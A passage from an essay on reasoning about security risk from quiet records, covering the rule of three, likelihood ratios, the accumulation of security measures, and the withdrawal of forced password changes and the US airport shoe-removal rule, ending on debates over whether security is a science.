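Stating the condition can greatly reduce the number of accounts needed, though. If a thief already has the hashed file, the relevant risk is far higher than one in a million. If he could recover half the short passwords and a quarter of the long ones, for example, fewer than a hundred accounts of each type would be enough to show the difference.

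The formula assumes that victims are independent of one another, but they often aren't. If a thief uses one stolen file to empty 47 accounts in a weekend, the bank has 47 victims but only one attack, so the number of victims is much weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Counting attacks instead corrects this, but it makes the numbers small again.

### The rule of three

The bank in the password example had no comparison group and had seen no thefts in ten years. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem because the number of thefts, the numerator of the estimated rate, is zero. Zero is not a safe estimate of the true rate, but the ten-year record limits how high that rate can plausibly have been.

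Suppose that successful attacks on the bank arrive independently, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). At high rates a quiet record would be a remarkable piece of luck, and we can ask how high the rate has to be before the chance of such luck falls to 5%. That happens when λT equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, or about 3. So the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is

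λ = 3/T

and for ten quiet years it is 0.3 attacks a year, or one every three years and four months. Most people would probably expect ten clean years to rule out more than that.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.3.

Doctors use the rule all the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths and even no complications. If none of n patients has come to harm, the risk to the next one could still be as high as 3/n. They give the formula for n above 30, since it is an approximation that gets worse for small numbers. (Anyone who treats the bank's ten years as ten patients, each either harmed or not,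 should put the limit at 26% and not 30%. This agrees with the rate of 0.3 attacks a year, because at that rate 26% of years would contain at least one attack.)

The same arithmetic applies to Herley's six-letter password. His fifteen years without incident are compatible with an average of one theft every five years, so the anecdote is even weaker evidence about one account than he made it sound.

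The limit is much lower, however, when we count a bank's customers instead of the bank itself. If a bank has 100,000 customers and nobody has guessed a password in ten years, the record covers a million customer-years, and the limit is three guessed passwords per million customers per year. This is reassuring about thieves who attack customers one at a time, but not about a thief who steals the whole password file. That theft happens to the bank as a whole, so the record for it still covers only ten years at one bank. The consultant and the bank from the first example could both be reading the record correctly, with the bank counting customers and the consultant counting banks.

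Treating the upper limit as an estimate is also a mistake. One quiet year is compatible with three attacks a year because the record is so short, but it gives no reason to expect three. The same problem arises when drug regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of these side effects look more common than they are.

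The exaggeration grows when people combine limits, a point that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes about medical risks. Suppose the bank's security manager lists ten different attacks, none of which has happened in ten years, and gives each a limit of 0.3 a year. The limits add up to three attacks a year, or thirty over the decade, though there were none. The limit for all ten attacks together is still 0.3 a year. The article also warns against comparing a risk estimated by the rule of three with one estimated by a different method. An attack that has never happened would get 0.3, while one that happened once in the same ten years might get its observed rate of 0.1, and the manager would wrongly spend the money on the first.

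### When silence is evidence

The rule of three gives a limit, but it doesn't distinguish between two rates below that limit or show how much a quiet record should change an existing opinion. Both require comparing hypotheses. Suppose the consultant puts the yearly risk of a successful attack on the bank at 20%, while the bank puts it at 1%. The probability of ten quiet years is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, if the consultant is right, and 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, if the bank is right. The record favours the bank's estimate because it is 8.4 times as probable under that estimate as under the consultant's.

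Philosophers of science use the law of likelihood to say what counts as evidence for a hypothesis. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The law also applies when the observation is that nothing happened, so the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong as a general rule. If an attack would have been evidence that the risk is high, then a year without one has to be evidence that the risk is low, though perhaps very weak evidence.

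A year with an attack favours the 20% hypothesis over the 1% hypothesis by 20 to 1, while a quiet year favours the 1% hypothesis by only 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24 to 1. It therefore takes about fourteen quiet years to cancel one year with an attack. Herley's asymmetry between what attacks and their absence can show remains, but it is one of degree.

A Bayesian, someone who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, multiplies her initial odds by this ratio. If she thought the two risks equally likely at first, she should now give the 1% hypothesis a probability of 89%. If she started out ten to one in favour of the 20% hypothesis, she should still slightly prefer it, so ten years without an attack can change people's beliefs a lot and still leave them disagreeing.

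Quiet years also do little to distinguish one low risk from another. The same record favours a 1% risk over a 2% risk by only 1.1 to 1, and it would take about 210 quiet years to reach 8 to 1. A bank that needs to know whether its risk is 1% or 2% won't find out from its own history.

None of this refutes the claim that somebody will breach the bank *eventually*. A breach is certain in the long run whether the constant yearly risk is 1% or 20%, but the average wait is a hundred years at 1% and five years at 20%. So the Bayesian reply does not refute Herley's claim about open-ended predictions, but a record without attacks is still evidence of roughly how soon a breach will come, which is what the bank most wants to know.

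Choosing the starting odds is difficult, and there is more than one way to start from ignorance. If we treat every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, ten years without an attack leave an estimated yearly risk of one in twelve, or 8.3%. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, leaves 4.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to such starting points because they can give conflicting advice, and recommends using whatever one actually knows, because it is "better to be candid than conservative".

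A candid estimate of a bank's risk comes mostly from the records of other banks. Suppose that fifty similar banks had one password file stolen among them over ten years. That is one theft in 500 bank-years, or 0.2% a year for each bank. Adding this bank's own ten years without a theft lowers the estimate only to one in 510, so its own record hardly matters once there is a base rate from elsewhere. The consultant can dispute whether the other banks are similar, but that dispute is more useful than the one about "yet" because both sides can check the facts.

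The philosopher Matthew Brewer thinks the probabilistic account misdescribes how some scientists reason. On that account, absence of evidence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected. Scientists who study the distant past seldom expect to find much, since most traces have vanished, but they still treat missing traces as evidence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer concludes that this reasoning is justified because it gives researchers a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses, the other assumptions on which the inference depends.

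The objection works against the word "highly". The law of likelihood requires only that an attack be *more* expected on one hypothesis than on the other, and a small difference still gives weak evidence. But Brewer's positive suggestion applies well to security. When a bank takes its lack of recorded thefts as a sign that it is safe, it should question everything that inference assumes, including whether its staff would have noticed a theft.

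The same reasoning shows when a trial that finds no difference should count against a measure. In the trial with 47 million user-years in each group, the probability of finding no significant difference is 95% if the measure does nothing and 20% if it halves the risk. A null result therefore favours "does nothing" over "halves the risk" by nearly 5 to 1. If the bank with 100,000 customers runs the trial for one year, the probability of seeing no victims in either group is 90% if the measure does nothing and 93% if it halves the risk, so that result barely favours either hypothesis. Herley's point about low base rates is thus a good reason to discount a null result from the bank's trial, but not from the large one.

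### Quiet years with the measure in place

The 8-to-1 figure assumes that the bank did not have the measure the consultant recommends. If the bank had instead adopted the measure ten years ago, and the measure could stop any attack, the bank would have had ten quiet years whether attackers tried often or hardly ever. The ratio would then be 1 to 1, and the record would give no evidence about which of the two risks the bank would have faced without protection.

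Most measures stop some attacks and let others through, so most records lie in between. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as a measure stops more attacks. The two risks, 1% and 20%, are what the bank would face each year with no measure, and the ratio shows how strongly ten quiet years favour the lower one.

| Share of attacks the measure stops | Chance of ten quiet years if the risk is 1% | Chance of ten quiet years if the risk is 20% | Ratio |
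|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 10.7% | 8.4 |
| Half | 95.1% | 34.9% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 99.0% | 81.7% | 1.2 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The better a security measure works, the less its owner can learn about whether it was needed. The records of lax sites are therefore much more informative than those of strict ones. Fidelity's rule was lax enough for guessers to succeed, so a year in which none did was weak evidence about how many people were trying. Under Bank of America's stricter rule, there could have been no successful guesses that year whether or not anybody was trying.

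Usually the owner doesn't know how well the measure works either, and in that case she can learn something from years without attacks. Suppose she begins with four equally likely possibilities. The annual risk of an attack without the measure is either 1% or 20%, and the measure stops either every attack or none. After ten years without an attack, the probability that the risk is high and the measure useless falls from 25% to under 4%. The other three possibilities remain almost equally likely, at 33% for high risk with a perfect measure, 33% for low risk with a perfect measure, and 30% for low risk with a useless one.

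After ten years without an attack, the bank can be fairly confident that it wasn't relying on an ineffective measure while crime was high. But the same ten years make it more likely both that the measure protected the bank and that the bank never faced much of a threat, so people who hold either view can reasonably cite them as evidence.

Some security measures record the attacks they stop. A lockout logs every wrong guess at the login page, so a bank can see whether people are trying to guess passwords, even if none of them gets in. A long password keeps no such record. If a thief copies the file of hashed passwords, fails to crack it and gives up, the bank may never find out. Even a good log misses the people whom the measure deterred from trying, so an empty log might mean either that nobody was interested or that the measure deterred those who were.

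If the bank had a lockout throughout its ten years without a guessed password, its record is evidence that six-character passwords are adequate when combined with a lockout. The bank can fairly cite that record to a consultant who wants only the passwords changed, but the record doesn't show that the bank could safely remove the lockout.

### What a quiet record can miss

All these calculations assume that a successful attack would have appeared in the record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The rule of three addresses only the second question.

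If the bank would notice only a share d of successful attacks, the upper limit becomes 3/(dT). With d at 10%, ten quiet years are compatible with three attacks a year instead of 0.3. The likelihood ratio also drops, from 8.4 to 1.2, because an unnoticed attack is missing from the record, just like one that the measure stopped. Noticing one attack in ten therefore reduces the number of recorded attacks as much as stopping nine in ten. If the bank would never notice an attack, even a long record without attacks would be no evidence.

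*Missing data as data* illustrates the point with burglary. If 99% of a town's people truthfully report having had no burglary, we can be more confident that burglary is rare there than if only 10% do. Money missing from a bank account is close to the 99% case, because customers read their statements and complain. Somebody secretly reading a company's email is closer to the 10% case.

A bank can get some idea of d by paying testers to attack it and counting how many of the attacks its staff notice. However, hired testers may be easier to spot than a real intruder who has taken trouble to stay hidden, and no such exercise can measure what share of the best-hidden attacks go unnoticed.

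Some attackers may still be preparing. If an attack typically takes three years from the first intrusion to any sign of damage, a ten-year record covers only seven years of intrusions, and the limit rises from 0.3 to 0.43 a year. If it takes longer than ten years, the record covers none, and the absence of attacks is what both the consultant and the bank would have predicted. The consultant's "yet" is most reasonable in this case. He could still make it testable by saying how long he thinks the preparation takes, since a continued absence of attacks after that time would begin to count against his claim.

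Conditions can also change faster than the data accumulate. The rule of three and the 8-to-1 ratio both assume that the risk stayed the same for ten years. If a new cracking tool appeared two years ago, only the years since then are relevant to the present risk. Two years without an attack are compatible with as many as 1.5 attacks a year, and favour an annual risk of 1% over one of 20% by only 1.5 to 1. Relaxing a rule can also make the bank's record out of date, if thieves hear about it.

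Trials of a security measure are harder for small organisations than for large ones because they take longer. A website with 100 million accounts can complete a trial in a year, before its attackers have changed very much, and repeat it when they do. A bank with 100,000 customers would need about 1,000 years, and its attackers would change greatly during the trial.

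## Why security measures accumulate, and how some have been withdrawn

An organisation that can't run a conclusive trial of a security measure still has to decide whether to keep it, and often keeps it by default. Herley thinks the logic of necessity claims explains why. A new attack, or even a plausible description of one, is a reason to add a measure, but nobody can ever observe that a measure is unnecessary, so organisations tend to add measures and not remove them. Herley writes that there is "no mechanism whatever" for rejecting measures. This is a claim about what people do as well as about logic, so we can check it against history, and people have withdrawn some measures.

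### How mistakes pile up

Herley says that waste inevitably accumulates unless the process for accepting measures is free of errors. Suppose a company adopts ten measures a year, one of them useless, and never drops any. After twenty years it has 200 measures, 20 of them useless. The number of useless measures has grown, but their share is still one in ten.

The share of useless measures rises once good measures go out of date. If 5% of the useful measures lose their purpose each year, because attackers have changed their methods or the company has retired the equipment, about 85 of the 200 are useless after twenty years. Herley's exception for an error-free process is too generous, because a company that never made a mistake when adopting a measure would still end up with about 72 useless ones unless it also had a way to notice when a measure stopped being useful.

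Rules that are each reasonable can also become impossible to follow together. People hear that every account needs its own strong password and that they must never write one down. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot worked out what this would require of someone with 100 accounts, and Herley repeats the result in his paper. If each password is random and has 40 bits, or about a trillion possibilities, the user has to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

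The 4,525 bits consist of 4,000 for the passwords and 525 for knowing which password goes with which account, since there are 100! ways to match them up and log₂(100!) is about 525. This looks like double counting, because a list of the passwords in alphabetical order of the accounts takes 4,000 bits and already contains the matching. The conclusion still holds, since nobody is going to memorise 4,000 random bits either.

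Herley says the absurdity comes from treating a sufficient measure, a different password at each site, as necessary ninety-nine times over. A password manager, a program that stores the passwords, solves the problem by adding another measure and relaxing the advice never to write passwords down.

People who can't follow every security rule need to know which ones to skip. Herley argues that the profession can't tell them, citing the wide disagreement in Iulia Ion, Rob Reeder and Sunny Consolvo's survey of 231 security experts. This doesn't prove that there is no right order of priority, since the experts may have had different users in mind, such as a journalist with powerful enemies or a pensioner who banks online. But if somebody had measured how much harm each measure prevents, the experts would have had a common starting point. Herley notes that even then the size of the effect would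 be only one consideration, because measures also differ in cost.

Useless measures are more harmful than they look because security advice is not ranked. Herley says most users seem to tune out when they face a long, unranked list of advice. If so, a pointless tip about choosing passwords takes up some of the attention a user might have given to a good tip about phishing.

### Who pays for a mistake

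Security measures accumulate partly because officials can't prove that a rule is unnecessary, and partly because they have more to lose by dropping a rule than by keeping it. An official without proof could still drop a rule on a reasonable guess, but if an attack followed, he would personally get the blame. If he keeps a rule that takes one minute from each of a million passengers a day, they lose almost 17,000 hours a day in total, but no passenger loses enough to complain much. He may therefore keep a rule that he privately believes is useless.

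In the lecture that introduced Herley's result to a Dutch audience, Dekker describes two further incentives, one of which is personal liability. Two recent European laws, the NIS2 directive on network security and the DORA regulation for the financial industry, make executives personally liable for blameworthy security failures. Dekker expects that these executives would "rather be safe than sorry". He is still very happy with both laws, partly because they require companies to hire hackers to test their defences. The laws therefore produce evidence about which defences fail, but they also make executives more reluctant to remove any.

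The other reason security measures accumulate is money. Dekker took part in a Dutch Safety Board investigation of flaws in Citrix, a program that many organisations use for remote access. He says he learned from it that security had become a revenue model for the IT industry. Software companies save money by releasing products with flaws, and security companies earn money by protecting customers from those flaws. Dekker calls the security industry useful and even essential, but a firm that sells a security product has little reason to look for customers who could do without it.

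Dekker calls the result "cyber senescence", meaning that defences age as they accumulate controls whose effects are uncertain. He takes the idea from the octopus, which by his account lives only three or four years before its body falls apart. Evolution favoured octopuses that developed quickly, and genes that do their damage late in life stayed in the population. Similarly, he argues, companies are pressed to respond to each new threat but have very little incentive to clean up afterwards, so controls build up until they become dangerous themselves.

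Dekker's best examples are failures of security products. In 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon Sensor, which protects computers against attack and needs far-reaching access to do so. About 8.5 million computers crashed. In 2025 a faulty update to a system that manages automated traffic caused widespread outages at the internet company Cloudflare. Both cases show that a security measure can do harm, but they don't show that it was wasteful, since many of the crashed computers may well have needed protection. A long list of controls isn't evidence of waste by itself either, because organisations also have more software to protect than they used to. Dekker doesn't claim to know how to tell useless controls from useful ones, and lists this as a question for his research.

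The harm a measure does matters for the ratchet, however, because people can observe it. Herley accepts that if people with a measure fare worse than people without it, this shows that the measure makes things worse. So a sceptic who can never show that a measure is unnecessary might still show that it is harmful, and this was part of the case against forcing people to change their passwords.

### Forced password changes

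For decades, many organisations made people choose a new password every few months even if nothing had gone wrong. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) describes the practice as a staple of computer security for over a quarter of a century. NIST's older guidelines also favoured regular resets, according to ISACA's *NIST's New Password Rule Book*.

One early justification for regular password changes was that computers were slow. If a thief needs several months to crack a password and its owner changes it every month, the thief ends up with a password that no longer works. Faster computers defeated this argument, because a thief who needs only an hour can usually use the password before it changes. This doesn't fit the ratchet well, because here an increase in attackers' abilities counted against a measure. A determined believer could have asked for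 hourly changes instead, and no observation would have refuted him, but changing passwords that often would have been absurdly impractical.

The other justification was that a forced change was meant to lock out a thief who had the password and hadn't been noticed. This helps only if he wants to come back, and does no good if he empties the account on the first day. If passwords change every three months, a thief who steals one at a random moment can use it for about six weeks on average. After that, he has to work out the new one.

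Zhang and colleagues measured how hard that is, using accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months. They obtained 51,141 hashed passwords from 10,374 defunct accounts used between 2004 and 2009. Each account had a sequence of four to fifteen passwords, with no names attached. The researchers cracked 31,075 of the passwords, first with standard tools and then with a program they had written for the study, which they ran on accounts where the standard tools had found a password. They kept the 7,752 accounts in which they had cracked at least one password other than the last.

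The program started from an old password and tried small changes to it, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", capitalising a letter or moving a block of characters to the other end. The researchers used four-fifths of the accounts to train it on which changes to try first and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth. Starting from a randomly chosen old password, it found a randomly chosen later one in 41% of accounts, taking less than three seconds on average when it succeeded. It succeeded in 63% of accounts whose owners had already made this kind of small change once.

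Those results are for an offline attack, whereas a thief at a login page gets only a few guesses. With a version of the program built from the 50 most successful changes, the thief could get into 13% of accounts within five guesses and 18% within ten.

The sample over-represents weak passwords, because it leaves out 2,622 accounts for which the researchers had no suitable cracked password to start from. But even if the program had failed on all of those, it would still have succeeded on 31% of the full set of accounts.

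This refutes the claim that a forced change is *sufficient* to lock out a thief who knows the old password, but not the claim that it helps. The program failed in 59% of the accounts offline, and a thief with ten guesses at the login page would have failed in 82%. Zhang and colleagues reasonably concluded that their results called the practice into question, but they didn't count break-ins. They also had no comparable passwords from a system without expiry, so they couldn't check earlier reports that frequent changes lead people to choose simpler passwords.

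In 2017 NIST advised organisations not to require periodic password changes. In its FAQ on the guidelines, *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, it explained that people who know a password will soon expire are more inclined to pick a weak one. They also tend to alter the old password in predictable ways that a thief can copy, so requiring changes gives a false sense of security. In 2025 NIST turned the advice into a prohibition, changing "should not" to "shall not". A site must still force a change if there is evidence that somebody has obtained the password.

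A defender of the old rule could reasonably object that it was meant for thefts that leave no such evidence. Answering that objection properly would require knowing how many thieves hold a password unnoticed for months, and how many accounts are lost because forced changes make people choose worse passwords. The North Carolina study measured neither, but it showed that the rule's main benefit was much smaller than its supporters had assumed, which made the rule's drawbacks harder to justify.

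The prohibition came fifteen years after that study. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment on NIST's draft, Hickford (2024) wrote that many security professionals he had worked with still believed that NIST recommended expiry, even after NIST had changed its position. This is one man's experience, but it suggests how a measure can keep its authority after the institution behind it withdraws support. NIST also replaced measures as it removed them. ISACA lists greater password length and a ban on known bad passwords among the changes that accompanied the end of routine resets.

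### Shoes at the airport

In 2016, Schneier cited the requirement to take off shoes at airports as an example of a rule that officials find easier to impose than to lift, in a discussion of Herley's paper. The US government lifted the requirement in 2025.

The shoe-removal rule goes back to a passenger who tried to detonate explosives in his shoes on a flight to the United States in 2001. The government began requiring passengers to take their shoes off in 2006, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). Since 2013, passengers in the PreCheck programme, which costs about $78 for five years, have been allowed to keep them on, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025). The government checks these passengers' backgrounds, so it has in effect judged that vetting can replace shoe removal.

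On 8 July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the rule at all US airports. Her department promised more hospitality and shorter waits in an announcement that appears in Albuquerque International Sunport's *No More Bare Feet* (2025). At a press conference, Noem credited new technology and several layers of screening. She also cited a pilot programme, according to K-LOVE's *Effective Immediately* (2025).

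Shorter waits are a benefit whether or not anyone is hiding a bomb in a shoe, and passengers could see them. The argument from technology is a sufficiency claim, that the scanners and the other layers will catch a bomb in a shoe someone is still wearing. Testers can try to refute it without waiting for a real attack, by walking through a checkpoint with a fake bomb.

The department's inspector general ran covert tests of this kind. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the tests led investigators to ask whether the technology could find threats in footwear well enough for the new shoes-on policy. The scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*. The inspector general had alerted Noem's office in August 2025, within weeks of the change, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims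 Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. His full report is classified, so the public can't tell how often the fake weapons got through.

The department let only 13 people see a key finding, and the leaders of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, were not among them. Noem told Congress that her department had carried out all the recommendations, but the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote in a memo of 4 March 2026 that he had received no evidence of this. Herley worries about security measures for which no feedback is possible, but in this case feedback existed and the department kept it from the agency that needed to act on it.

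In April 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA bring the rule back. She called its removal "reckless" and accused Noem, who had by then left office, of a "willingness to gamble the American people's security". Duckworth based her case on covert tests, so she didn't have to wait for an attack to make it. An official considering dropping a measure can expect this kind of blame, while nobody had to answer in the same way for the nineteen years of queues.

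The travel blog View from the Wing replied that there was no indication that shoe removal had ever stopped a plot. Even if so, the rule could have worked by discouraging people from trying. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation in Denver, makes this point about screening in general, asking how often it keeps an attack from taking place. We also couldn't learn much from the months after the change. The new policy was still in force in April 2026, and by the rule of three, even nine months without an attempted shoe bombing would be compatible with a rate of up to four attempts a year.

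The evidence for screening as a whole was once much stronger. The government introduced universal screening of passengers and baggage in January 1973, and hijackings of US airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Chance is a poor explanation for such a large drop, although, as Rahmanan says, screening wasn't the only cause. This comparison is possible only because hijackings were so common, and shoe bombs have been far too rare for a similar one.

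Schneier still counts shoe removal among the rules that don't make passengers safer. He told Rahmanan that the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they have to fight back. If a locked door is enough to keep a hijacker from the controls, confiscating every small blade adds little. This argument works for blades but not for shoes, because a cockpit door doesn't stop a bomb in the cabin.

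### What argued the measures out

Neither measure was withdrawn because of evidence about outcomes. No one showed that accounts without forced password changes suffer fewer break-ins, or that flights are equally safe when passengers keep their shoes on. For passwords, a study refuted an assumption on which the measure depended, and NIST judged that the measure's side effects made things worse. For shoes, visible delays and a claim about new technology were enough to end the rule. Covert tests later contradicted that claim, but the rule had not returned by April 2026, which suggests that shorter queues mattered more than the scanners.

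Neither case contradicts Herley's formal result. One can still claim that every organisation without forced password changes will eventually suffer for it, or that somebody will one day bring down an aircraft with a shoe bomb, and nothing that has happened refutes either claim. But measures can still be rejected. Herley said in his interview with the IEEE that the profession had taken decades to figure out that its password advice was wrong, so it must have had some way of finding out, even if an indirect one. People who recommend a measure usually explain how it works, and parts of that explanation can be tested even if the claim that the measure is necessary can't. Once it was clear that many new passwords gave little protection against a thief who knew the old one, supporters of expiry could still call it necessary, but they had a much weaker explanation of why.

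Two withdrawals disprove the claim that security measures are never withdrawn, but they don't show how often useless measures are removed. Both withdrawals were slow or contested, as we would expect if Herley is right about how hard it is to argue that a measure is unnecessary and Dekker is right about the incentives.

It also remains easier to discover that a measure was wrongly withdrawn than that it was wrongly kept. A bomb could show that ending shoe removal was a mistake, and covert tests can give a warning before that happens, but no year without an attack between 2006 and 2025 could have shown that the rule was useless. An organisation that wants to correct both kinds of mistake therefore has to test the reasons for its existing measures deliberately, as Zhang and colleagues did with old passwords, because ordinary experience will mostly reveal the measures it lacks.

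## Whether security can be a science

In an established science, people routinely test the reasons behind their beliefs. In 2010 the US Defense Department doubted that computer security worked this way. It complained that it could hardly tell whether a change to its networks had made them more or less secure, let alone by how much. In *Cyber Security*, King (2010), the department's deputy director for cyber security technology, asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether a science of computer security was possible.

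JASON's *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010) gave a hopeful answer, with large reservations. It saw no laws of nature to discover, because people had built every part of computing and attackers kept changing their methods. It said the field most needed a common language and agreed ways of running experiments that would let one group repeat another's work. It could offer no definitive measure of how secure a system was.

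US agencies were already paying for work of this kind. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two research funders had sponsored a workshop in 2008, and the NSA later funded groups at four universities, a yearly conference and a prize for the best paper. The NSA called for "laws, axioms and provable theories" that would hold across particular systems and attacks, in a definition of security science that *Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) quotes. A 2011 federal plan aimed to have a body of such laws within ten years. A British institute founded in 2012 had the more modest goal of collecting evidence on how much risk a method removes and what the method costs, including lost productivity.

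*Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) reviewed these programmes and found no agreement on what a science of security would be. Even the judges of the NSA's prize disagreed. One of them, Dan Geer, reported that some cared most about a paper's purpose, others cared most about its methods, and still others hoped for a unifying theory.

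### Herley and van Oorschot's diagnosis

Herley and van Oorschot compared security research with what scientists in other fields take for granted. They picked examples to illustrate faults and did not count how often the faults occurred, so their review shows only what kinds of mistakes researchers make.

Their main complaint is that researchers confuse deductive statements with empirical ones. A deductive statement follows from definitions and axioms, as Pythagoras' theorem does, so no observation can contradict it. An empirical statement is about the world and may turn out to be wrong. Take the claim that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key, where a key is the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message. If "more secure" just means "longer", the claim is true by definition and implies nothing about who will read the message. By that definition a 16-bit key is more secure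 than an 8-bit one, although a computer can try every key of either length in an instant. A longer key also gives no extra protection against a thief who copies it from its owner's machine.

The claim becomes informative once we add an assumption about the attacker. Suppose he can't steal the key but can test a trillion keys a second. He would need about seven months to try every 64-bit key and about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key, so the longer key protects far better against him. Whether any such attacker wants to read this message is an empirical question. Herley and van Oorschot point out that tautologies can justify a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, as easily as a strong password.

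The same confusion affects mathematical proofs of security. The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk wrote that only a formal model, not measurement, can show that attacks on a scheme are infeasible. Herley and van Oorschot agree about measurement, but reply that a proof can't show this either, because it covers only a model of the system, as the seL4 proof did. In 2009 three researchers published an attack on a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Other cryptographers had already proved that variant secure, but their proof left out the way real programs report errors. An attacker could send small pieces of encrypted text, watch how the receiving computer reacted, and extract the hidden message a little at a time.

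Herley and van Oorschot still value proofs, because a proof narrows down what could be wrong. Diffie–Hellman key exchange depends on a few well-understood assumptions. Knowing these assumptions helped researchers work out where the weakness in its implementation might be after reports that the NSA had found a way round it.

The rule that a password must mix capitals, digits and symbols combines several other faults. Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended it in the late 1970s, after finding that people chose English words. They assumed the rule would lead people to choose random-looking strings. This was a testable prediction about human behaviour, but they also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard for a site to see what its users had chosen. A NIST standard later helped to spread the rule, and for three decades hardly anyone checked the prediction.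 When researchers did, they found it was wrong. Herley and van Oorschot accept that the assumption may have looked reasonable at first, but they object that people treated its reasonableness as a substitute for a test.

During those decades, a site could always defend requiring mixed characters with the untestable claim that they were necessary to avoid harm, or with the circular argument that security, by definition, required them.

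Researchers also leave assumptions unstated. Some call a browser warning effective if more people abandon the page after seeing it, which assumes that leaving was worth the trouble. Herley and van Oorschot say a more realistic aim is to minimise the sum of the risk and the burden of avoiding it. The organisers of one workshop tried for three years to get authors to state their hypotheses, with almost no success, because enforcing the requirement would have left the workshop without any papers.

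Security researchers break systems all the time, but this doesn't answer the complaint that they seldom try to refute anything, because breaking a system refutes a belief only if someone thought the system was secure. Return-oriented programming refuted the common assumption among researchers that attackers who couldn't insert their own code into a program couldn't make it behave maliciously. The attack strung together fragments of the program's own legitimate code. Many attack papers show only that something is possible. They help to drive the ratchet by leaving readers with the impression that everyone now needs a defence, without any evidence about who does.

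Some researchers argue that security can't meet the standards of other sciences because attackers are intelligent and the technology keeps changing. Herley and van Oorschot reply that biologists study pathogens that evolve, and that people in unscientific fields commonly claim their field is unique.

### Problems with falsifiability

Much of this diagnosis depends on Popper's criterion, and philosophers have found several problems with it. Herley and van Oorschot describe some of them in an appendix.

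We never test a claim on its own, only together with other assumptions. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis. A fossil rabbit in Precambrian rock would seem to refute the theory of evolution, but geologists may have misdated the rock. Similarly, a bank that blames every theft on phishing can keep its claim that long passwords stop guessing, because it gives up only the assumption that the thief guessed the password. One successful attack may therefore not be enough to refute a claim that a security measure is sufficient. This weakens Herley's contrast between sufficiency claims, which can be refuted, and necessity claims, which can't, but it doesn't make necessity claims any easier to refute.

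An untestable claim can also be part of a testable one. "All ravens are black and the Loch Ness monster exists" is falsifiable, because a white raven would refute it. A policy might likewise state that long passwords resist guessing and that thieves will eventually guess every short one. The policy as a whole is falsifiable, even though nothing could refute the second claim. Anyone who applies Popper's test to security advice therefore has to separate the advice into individual claims first.

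In the philosopher Carl Hempel's raven paradox, "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe seems to be evidence that all ravens are black, which is absurd. Evidently, an observation can be consistent with a claim without being good evidence for it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo deals with this by defining a severe test as one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. A theft from one customer with a short password is not a severe test of the claim that every such customer will be robbed, because some thefts would happen even if most short passwords stayed safe for ever. Unlike Popper's standard, Mayo's gives weight to supporting evidence, but open-ended necessity claims do no better under it.

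Popper himself had trouble applying his falsifiability criterion. He once called Darwinism untestable and later recanted. He also refused to say when we may rely on a theory that has survived its tests, which gives no guidance to a bank that must decide what to rely on.

### The reply from Spring, Moore and Pym

Spring and colleagues think the criterion is outdated. They connect it with logical empiricism, a movement that developed in Vienna between the world wars and tried to use formal logic to link observation to general knowledge. Its members hoped to verify statements, and Popper replied that we can only falsify them. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists work with exemplary cases, which he called paradigms, rather than with logical statements. Spring and colleagues say that by 1970 critics had changed the movement's doctrines beyond recognition. In their view, Herley and van Oorschot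 still rely on the original doctrines and therefore judge security too harshly.

Spring and colleagues object in particular to the idea that refuting evidence is definitive. That is true only of precise logical statements in a well-defined setting, and useful statements in biology and sociology are seldom like that. They also say that Popper gives researchers little practical help, because knowing that a claim is falsifiable doesn't tell them how to design a reliable observation or which concepts to use. They would rather ask why security research produces unsatisfactory results than whether it is scientific. They think it is already a science, and they answer five common complaints to the contrary.

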